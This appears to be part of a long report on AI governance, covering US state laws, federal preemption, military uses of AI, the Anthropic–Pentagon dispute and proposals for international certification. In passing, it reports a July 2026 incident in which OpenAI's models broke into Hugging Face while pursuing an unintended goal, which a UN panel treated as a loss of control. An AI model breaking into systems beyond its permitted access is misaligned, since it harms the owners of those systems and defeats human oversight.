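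| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 works mainly by making a company keep its own published promises, which turns part of a voluntary framework into a legal duty. It also forbids misleading statements about the risks. But the company still chooses its promises, and it can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its central pledge in February 2026. The $1 million fine is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the largest developers take in far more.

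California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which the EU does not clearly require. But it counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers in ways that show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not meet either condition. Illinois has since passed a law that also includes annual third-party audits, according to Huxiu.

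New York's law shows that a strict rule can become weaker as it converges with another. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted changes that made the fines much lower and brought the law close to California's. Developers got nearly the same rules in both states, though New York kept its shorter reporting deadline.

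### Attempts to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, a federal law can override, or "preempt", state laws on the same subject. AI companies and their allies have sought such a law since 2025. The Senate rejected an early attempt in July of that year, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to achieve some of the same aims without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but it can make the law expensive to keep, and a state that depends on the funding may give in before a court rules.

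In June 2026, a draft bill in the House of Representatives again sought to preempt state laws through legislation, this time for three years. The time limit answers the worry that Congress would permanently stop states from regulating AI. But Anthropic had published the first company safety framework less than three years earlier, so even a temporary ban could cover a large part of the technology's development.

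Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules would burden developers, especially start-ups that cannot afford a lawyer for every state. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025. The California effect also raises a democratic objection, because if a developer applies the strictest state's rules everywhere, people in Texas live under a law their representatives never voted on.

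The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is fairly weak for the most advanced models. Most of those thousand bills dealt with other subjects or failed, the strictest parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt small companies, and the two laws closely match each other. The complaint is stronger for rules on everyday uses such as hiring, where a small business may have to follow several states' definitions of discrimination.

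Opponents reply that preemption without a federal standard would remove weak state laws and leave no binding rules in their place, since the White House accord and the government's testing programme are both voluntary. A federal statute with binding duties, by contrast, could reach developers in every state, draw on classified intelligence about threats and give the United States a single position to align with other countries' rules. Whether preemption is a good idea therefore depends mostly on what replaces the state laws.

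Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will control them from January 2027. Any bill they pass will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Developers want uniform rules and many Democrats want binding ones, so both sides have something to trade. The state laws remain valid until Congress acts or a court intervenes.

### Do strict rules explain Europe's lag?

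People who oppose strict AI laws often point to Europe, which has many rules and few leading AI companies. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, American institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, compared with 15 from China and three from Europe.

Regulation does have drawbacks. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. Some of the lost apps would have become popular, so the loss was not limited to useless software. Small developers suffer most from compliance costs because they have fewer sales over which to spread them.

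The AI Act cannot have caused the lag, because the gap was already wide when the Act became law. A 2024 report for the Commission by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, describes several other causes. European funds raised 5% of the world's venture capital, while American funds raised 52% and Chinese funds 40%. European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of a billion dollars between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi also blamed regulation, and counted about 100 EU laws that focus on technology. But part of his complaint was that member states apply European rules differently, which better harmonisation could fix.

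Comparisons with other countries also suggest that regulation is not the main cause. Britain has left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet it attracted only $4.5 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $109 billion in the United States, according to the same Stanford report. The comparison is imperfect because Britain kept the GDPR. China strictly controls what chatbots may say and still has the best open-weight models. Bradford, who described the Brussels effect, attributes Europe's weakness mainly to fragmented markets, scarce risk capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent. Emery-Xu and colleagues also deny that European governance caused the gap, but they warn that national standards could make it harder to close.

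The risk to competitiveness depends on whom a rule burdens. The duties for general-purpose models apply equally to Mistral, OpenAI and any Chinese company that sells in the EU, so they give foreign developers no legal advantage among European customers. Mistral is at a disadvantage only if it follows the same rules in other markets and its competitors there do not. The high-risk rules fall more heavily on European hospitals, banks and manufacturers that want to use AI, and their competitors abroad may face no such rules. The competitiveness argument is therefore stronger for the high-risk rules, which the EU postponed.

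## Do national rules reach military uses of AI?

The EU AI Act classifies software that helps a hospital decide which emergency patients to treat first as high-risk and will impose strict requirements on it, but not on software that helps an army decide which buildings to bomb. Most civilian AI laws have a similar gap for military uses, where a dual-use technology can do some of its worst harm.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The exemption depends on purpose, so it covers private arms makers as well as defence ministries. *Recital 24* gives two main reasons for it: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law is a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force.

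The Act can start or stop applying to a system as its use changes. It does not apply when an army buys a civilian image-recognition program and uses it to find tanks, even if the army changes nothing in the program. If the police later borrow the army's version to look for a suspect, they must make sure it complies. A company that sells one system for both military and civilian use must follow the Act's rules, but these do not limit what the army does with the system.

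National security, which the EU's AI Act excludes, is hard to separate in practice from ordinary public security, which the Act covers. Watching a suspected terrorist group could count as either. According to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, this difficulty will probably limit the exception's effect, and a future court ruling could narrow the exception. In 2020 the EU's highest court held that governments requiring telephone companies to keep customers' records could not escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security.

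Other jurisdictions have similar gaps. California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public.

### How a civilian model becomes a military one

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

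Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to behave well, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and makes customers accept a usage policy. The safeguard on Claude Gov cannot intervene. It only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Agencies have practical reasons to want a less restricted version. In 2025, for example, the commercial model refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

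If a European defence ministry used Claude to choose targets, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would still bind Anthropic because it also sells Claude to civilians in Europe. But the Act's rules on particular uses would not apply to the ministry, and the regulator could not ask how often the system mistook a school for a barracks. The safety framework that California requires of Anthropic would not need to cover the US government's lawful uses of the model either.

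Civilian rules still affect armies indirectly. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* argues that these rules shape the products defence ministries can buy, so the boundary between civilian and military AI is "porous" in both directions.

### The Pentagon's own rules

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is an internal Defense Department policy, Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in an urgent military need, but lawyers must still examine the weapon. The directive applies to weapon systems, so it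 probably doesn't cover a chatbot that only suggests targets for a person to approve.

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security. It prohibited a few uses, including some related to launching nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments and closer oversight for others. A later president can change or withdraw a framework like this without Congress's approval.

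On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum directing the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" terms into its contracts for AI services. Under those terms, a company's own usage policy could no longer prohibit anything the law allowed. The memorandum also set a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release and created a board that could waive requirements not set by statute.

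### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million when the two sides began to discuss wider use of Claude in autumn 2025. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. For example, American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into detailed profiles of millions of people.

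The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of these things. Its spokesman called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the Pentagon did not want weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The dispute was therefore mostly about who should decide. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had expected the military to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

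On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what the country needs for its defence. The two threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws and gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

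### Why two courts disagreed

Challenges under the two laws went to different courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. The law before her, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

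Much of Lin's reasoning addressed whether the government believed its own accusation. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. The government later discussed cooperation on Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

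A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", and that the majority thought no bad motive was necessary because the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote switch. The majority answered that the company influences Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. It also found that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

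Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law was meant for deceptive and subversive acts, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

The majority's concern about new versions is reasonable. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, but testers can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, and people could die if a model refused an order in battle. However, every AI developer shapes its models through training. If that ability is enough to justify a designation, the government could designate any AI supplier whose restrictions it dislikes. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

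The rulings differ on why the government acted, but they do not formally contradict each other because they interpret different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law in her case. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, since it has reversed three major panel rulings in favor of the executive since 2018. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal Lin's decision as well.

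Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems. Lin's ruling blocked the wider bans, so other agencies can use Claude, as can contractors in work unrelated to the military.

### How far a supplier can restrain a state

A company can refuse to sell a model or train it to decline certain tasks, but it has much less control once the model is running on a military network. Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor shut it down, so its two limits depended on the Pentagon's willingness to honor the contract.

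Refusing to sell works only if the buyer has no other supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Other suppliers will have noticed that the government punished a company for keeping a safety norm, whereas governments usually strengthen such norms by punishing companies that break them.

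Google's experience with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, was milder but had a similar result. Google's employees opposed the project in 2018, and after Google left, the Pentagon continued it with other companies. By 2025 Palantir, a data-analysis company, had a Maven contract worth up to about $1.3 billion.

Google's contract had reportedly been worth at least $9 million, very little for a company with annual revenue of more than $100 billion. Seven years later, military AI was a much larger market. In July 2025, five months after dropping its promise not to work on weapons, Google won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. In December, its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the military platform that Anthropic was negotiating over.

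Suppliers still have some power. Replacing a model takes months, so the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic and gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. A joint refusal by all the leading developers would be much harder to get around. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, though only in a personal capacity. But each developer could win the contract by being the first to give in.

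Another objection to company limits is democratic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of essential technology should not control how the military lawfully uses it. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. This is a good reason to prefer a law passed by Congress over a company's terms of service, but the Pentagon was asking for freedom to do anything existing law did not forbid. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was safe enough for autonomous weapons.

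### Talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Many favour banning weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and regulating other autonomous weapons. By early 2026, a group of government experts had drafted possible elements of an agreement but had produced no binding rules. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. It was due to report to a review conference in November 2026.

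An international agreement on autonomous weapons has wide support, but not from the countries that matter most. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging progress towards one, with the United States and Russia voting against. China says it would support a ban on "unacceptable" weapons, but it defines them so narrowly, for instance as impossible to switch off once launched, that few armies would want them.

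Voluntary principles on military AI have also lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a document at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The two countries agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check compliance.

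### Can the military check itself?

Governments have real reasons to keep civilian regulators away from weapons. A public report on which vehicles a targeting system fails to recognise would help an enemy disguise its tanks. Secrecy matters even more for cyber weapons, because a target that learns which flaw a weapon exploits can fix it. Some officials also fear that visible limits would weaken deterrence if an adversary did not adopt them too.

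Armies exempt from civilian law are still bound by the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the countries that joined it to check whether a new weapon would be legal. The United States never joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

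Internal review should work best at checking basic reliability, because commanders don't want weapons that fail or hit their own troops. It is less dependable when the harm falls on foreigners or on citizens under surveillance, or when leaders are in a hurry. The reviewers work for the people whose plans they are supposed to question. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks. In May he ordered the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office cut by about half.

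An outside body can review a secret program without making the review public. Since 1988 an independent American board has examined safety at the plants that make and maintain nuclear weapons. Its staff can see secret information, and the energy secretary must respond to its recommendations but can reject them. Congress could create a similar body for military AI and give it the power to stop a deployment. But a rival country could not read its secret reports, so the rival would still have reason to fear that the United States was taking shortcuts on safety, and to rush its own weapons into service.

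## Can countries agree on common rules for civilian AI?

Countries that would not open their weapons programmes to one another have agreed on common safety rules for civilian aircraft, ships and banks, without a world government to enforce them. In aviation and finance, an international body writes a standard and checks which countries meet it, and other countries limit their business with those that fail. Under Emery-Xu and colleagues' classification, this is a mixture of international regulation and national standards, because an international body sets the rule but states enforce it.

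### How Thai airlines lost new routes to Japan

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member countries, sets minimum standards for air safety. It audits governments, not airlines. One standard requires a government to check that an airline can operate safely before certifying it to carry passengers.

In January 2015, ICAO auditors visited Thailand and concluded that its aviation department was not doing these checks properly, a kind of failure ICAO calls a "significant safety concern". In March, Japan stopped approving new flights by Thai airlines, and South Korea took similar steps. NokScoot, a new budget airline based in Bangkok, had to cancel its planned flights to Tokyo. In June, ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name on its public website. In December, the US Federal Aviation Administration, which runs its own checks on whether countries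 meet ICAO standards, downgraded Thailand, which barred Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States.

Thailand replaced its regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, and NokScoot began flying to Tokyo the next year. The American restriction lasted until 2025.

ICAO never grounded a Thai aircraft, but it supplied a finding that other governments trusted, and each of them decided how to respond. The European Union looked at the same problems and chose not to ban Thai airlines. Other governments' restrictions also hurt Thai airlines whose own safety may have been good, which gave those airlines a strong reason to press the Thai government for better inspections.

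It is harder to say how many lives the system has saved. Civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though airlines by then carried thousands of times as many passengers. But aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly over those years.

### How a financial blacklist works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) uses a similar method against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set up the FATF in 1989 with 16 members, and the FATF now has about 40 members. Regional partner bodies have spread its 40 recommendations to more than 200 countries and territories. Assessors check whether a country has the right laws and whether its authorities use them.

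The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan of reforms. A few, such as North Korea and Iran, are on a "black list", and the FATF asks its members to take measures against them. Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but banks treat customers from grey-listed countries with more suspicion. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, International Monetary Fund, 2021) estimates that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its national income.

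There is fairly good evidence that listing changes laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing faster than others. Pakistan went onto the grey list in 2018. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of a militant group, of terrorist financing, after the authorities had mostly left him alone for years. Pakistan came off the list in 2022.

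It is much less clear whether listing reduces crime. The share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but nobody can measure money laundering well enough to know if it fell. A government that wants to leave the list has a reason to pass a law and then enforce it weakly, which is why the assessors look at results as well as laws. The pressure is weakest on countries that banks cannot avoid. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the country has never been on the grey list.

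### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes copying this arrangement for AI. A new International AI Organization would agree on minimum standards with national regulators. It would then certify a country, rather than its companies, once the country had adopted the standards and could enforce them. Participating countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop selling such countries advanced chips and other inputs.

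In the proposal's example, a certified country might have to license the development of any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who were training the most advanced models. The training threshold is a tenth of the one in the EU AI Act, and Trager and colleagues expected regulators would need to adjust it as methods improved. A small country without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

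A good reason to leave most inspections to national regulators is that a country with leading AI companies would not want foreign inspectors to learn how their models work. But setting international standards could also expose secrets. If a developer discovered how to train a model with a tenth of the computing power, regulators ought to lower the threshold, but explaining why would reveal the discovery to rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest confidentiality rules, or letting a country recommend a standard without giving its full reasons. They admit that countries will sometimes still refuse to share what they know.

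An alternative is to certify the AI systems themselves. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) favours accredited private certifiers whose decisions many countries would recognise, so that a company would not have to repeat tests in every market. This would suit a medical program or a hiring tool, but it would do less about a developer that keeps its most dangerous model in-house, because there would be no product to certify.

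The evidence that trade penalties would work is encouraging but indirect. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, which found that the main exceptions were agreements on trade and finance. This finding concerns treaties about trade, not safety treaties enforced through trade penalties. However, the review also concluded that enforcement was the only design choice with the potential to make other kinds of treaty more effective.

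### Who could afford to stay outside?

The testing game from the section on competition can show what certification would change. Suppose the players are now two countries, each choosing strict or lax rules. Without certification, each country gets 3 if both are strict, but a lax country gets 5 if the other is strict. With certification, the strict country bans the lax country's products. If 60% of the lax country's 5 came from sales there, it keeps only 2, less than the 3 it would get by being strict.

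| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A is lax | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is strict, A now does better by being strict too. But if both countries are lax, neither enforces anything, and a country that became strict on its own would still see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. Certification therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game with two stable outcomes, a good one in which both countries are strict and a bad one in which both are lax. The difficulty is getting enough large markets to become strict at the same time.

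Once the arrangement exists, the proposal would keep it going by making punishment automatic. To be certified, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Governments normally have to find the will to punish a violator, and each would rather leave the job to someone else. Under the proposal, they would have to organise to avoid imposing the punishment.

The trade penalty depends on how much a country sells to certified members. If a fraction m of its gain comes from those markets, being lax is worth 5(1 − m), which is less than 3 only when m is more than 40%. A small country that exports most of its software would probably join. A country that earned 10% of its gain in certified markets would get 4.5 by staying outside, so the penalty would not persuade it to join.

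The United States and China both have very large home markets, and other countries want their AI models. A ban on American AI would hurt European businesses that rely on it as well as American developers, so Europe might not carry it out. Trager and colleagues recognise that if a few key markets left, others could follow. Their plan therefore works best against small countries that try to attract developers with weak rules, which would be useful, but the main race is taking place elsewhere.

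Imports are also hard to police. An airport authority can see which airline has landed, but a car part looks the same whether or not its designers used an uncertified model. Customs officials would have to rely on records from every company in the supply chain, and people could still download an open-weight model from an uncertified country.

Trager and colleagues exclude from their proposal AI systems built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, because they think arms control would take too long and should not delay civilian rules. They hope that civilian standards will influence armies indirectly. But a trade ban is a weak threat against a weapons programme, whose purpose is not to earn money from exports. A government could also escape the standards by moving a civilian laboratory under military control.

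### What exists in December 2026

No country certifies another's AI rules in this way. International work on civilian AI has produced scientific reports, declarations, company pledges and one treaty.

| Process | Who takes part | What binds | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts from all regions | Nothing | A preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on the Hugging Face break-in in September |
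| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups | Nothing | A first meeting in Geneva in July 2026 |
| AI summits | Governments and companies, with a different host each time | Nothing | Declarations, an international scientific report and company safety pledges |
| Council of Europe convention | Members of this 46-country human rights organisation, the EU and other countries that choose to join | The treaty, for countries that ratify it | A text that opened for signature in September 2024 |
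| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7, supporting countries and companies that volunteer | Nothing | Eleven principles, a code of conduct and published company reports |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the Geneva meeting. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven areas, from the state of the science to economic effects and human rights. The panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, which is Collingridge's dilemma.

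The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI next published a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), about the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The panel identified three conditions that combined in this case: an unintended goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that countries may need to treat AI safety as a shared security problem rather than leave it to companies alone, since a local failure could spread across borders.

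A shared account of the evidence is useful because governments that disagree about the facts are unlikely to agree on a rule. But the UN's AI panel cannot make a company hand over information, and its standing with governments is fragile. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a body needs both scientific independence and political legitimacy to keep its authority.

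On the eve of the Geneva dialogue, Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) described it as a two-day meeting for governments, companies and others to discuss how to regulate AI. The dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. Its main advantage is that every country can attend.

The summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. They also commissioned a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which helped make such frameworks common in the industry. Later summits paid less attention to safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration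 in February 2025. Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but it contained only voluntary commitments.

The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty among these texts. It requires AI systems to respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. The EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it, but signing alone does not oblige them to carry it out. Five countries have to ratify the convention before it takes effect, and it had not taken effect by the end of 2025. Its scope is also limited because it leaves out national defence and lets countries exempt national security. Its duties apply to public bodies, but each country can decide how to deal with the risks from private companies, which build nearly all the most advanced models.

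The G7's code of conduct asks developers to test their models, report incidents and protect their systems from theft. Since 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' answers to a common set of questions about how they do this. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Outsiders can compare the answers, but nobody audits them, and a company can decline to answer.

Few countries take part in most of this work. In 2024, a UN advisory body looked at seven major initiatives and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) also describes many frameworks with few active participants. He observes that companies and civil society groups attend the meetings, but states still set the agenda and decide the final agreements.

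### One central body or several?

Some people think the remedy is a single organisation with authority over AI. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to assess the advantages and disadvantages of this approach in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*.

A central body can prevent contradictions between agreements. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, countries replaced harmful chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. One environmental agreement was worsening a problem that another was meant to solve, and governments did not agree on a correction until 2016. The World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Taking part in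 a single organisation also costs less, which matters to small countries and charities that cannot send experts to a dozen meetings.

The main drawback of negotiating common rules is that it is slow. Nineteen countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut in 1947. The 125 parties to the round of talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to take effect. Companies have developed several generations of AI models in much less time.

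A central body can also struggle to adapt when circumstances change. If it fails, everything that depends on it fails too, and the embarrassment may discourage governments from trying again. Lobbyists need to win over only one institution. A body that survives without achieving anything may be worse, because governments can cite it as a reason not to build a better one.

Agreements that include nearly every country rarely demand much of them. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement made most of its commitments non-binding so that an American president could join without Senate approval. Successive AI summits have similarly produced statements with more signatures and less specific promises about safety.

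When several bodies set rules, governments and companies can choose the one that suits them best, which may be the most lenient. This is known as forum shopping. In an AI race, a country that disliked a strict standard could support a vague one elsewhere and claim to be cooperating. But forum shopping can also make rules stricter. In the 1990s, campaigners frustrated with slow talks on landmines took the issue to a new forum and got a ban, although the United States, Russia and China did not join. The most powerful countries usually gain most from forum shopping, as when rich countries moved the protection of patents and copyright from UN bodies to the WTO.

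The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for several overlapping institutions. One organisation would struggle to assess the science, set technical standards, share the benefits with poor countries and manage military dangers. Separate bodies can each have members suited to their task, and they can start with voluntary agreements instead of waiting for a treaty. According to the paper, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is probably not a good model, since aviation is one industry while AI affects nearly all of them, and rivalry between the great powers makes a strong universal treaty unlikely. The paper predicts that existing agencies will deal with AI in their own fields, as the World Health Organization has begun to do for medicine.

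The Carnegie Endowment concedes that this arrangement can leave gaps, duplicate work and encourage rivals to set up competing institutions. It hopes countries will agree on shared principles early enough to keep the parts coordinated. Such principles are probably enough for medical software or technical formats, where nobody gains much by undercutting the rest, but they are not enough for the safety of the most advanced models, because a developer in a hurry needs only one important country with weaker rules.

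A compromise would be to centralise only a small part of AI governance. Cihon and colleagues note that a central body could limit itself to a few high-risk uses or to large-scale computing power. An organisation that certifies the most advanced models would be one such body, and other institutions could handle everything else. A short list of duties would also be easier to negotiate and revise than a general treaty on AI.

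Cihon and colleagues also warn that the real obstacle may be geopolitical, and if so, a new structure would only add another layer to the same dispute. The WTO and the International Monetary Fund became powerful with American support, but in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". Countries that already regulate AI, such as EU members and South Korea, could still begin by recognising one another's rules. Together they would have a large market and could set conditions for selling AI in it, but most leading models would still come from the United States and China.

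## How did nuclear non-proliferation work?

Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons never did. Nearly all of them belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard non-proliferation as the only kind of multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent for governing a powerful military technology.

### A bargain between unequal parties

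The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promised not to hand over nuclear weapons or help anyone else make them. All the other members promised never to acquire such weapons and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, with help in developing it, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

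Small countries had good reasons to accept such an unequal deal. If one of them built a bomb, its neighbours would probably follow, and it might end up no safer than before. The treaty gave each country some assurance that its neighbours were not building bombs either.

Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise this bargain into a model they call NPT+, which has three parts:

- Restrictions on spread keep the technology to a small group of countries.
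- Agreements or customs govern how the members of that group use it.
- Economic benefits compensate the countries that go without.

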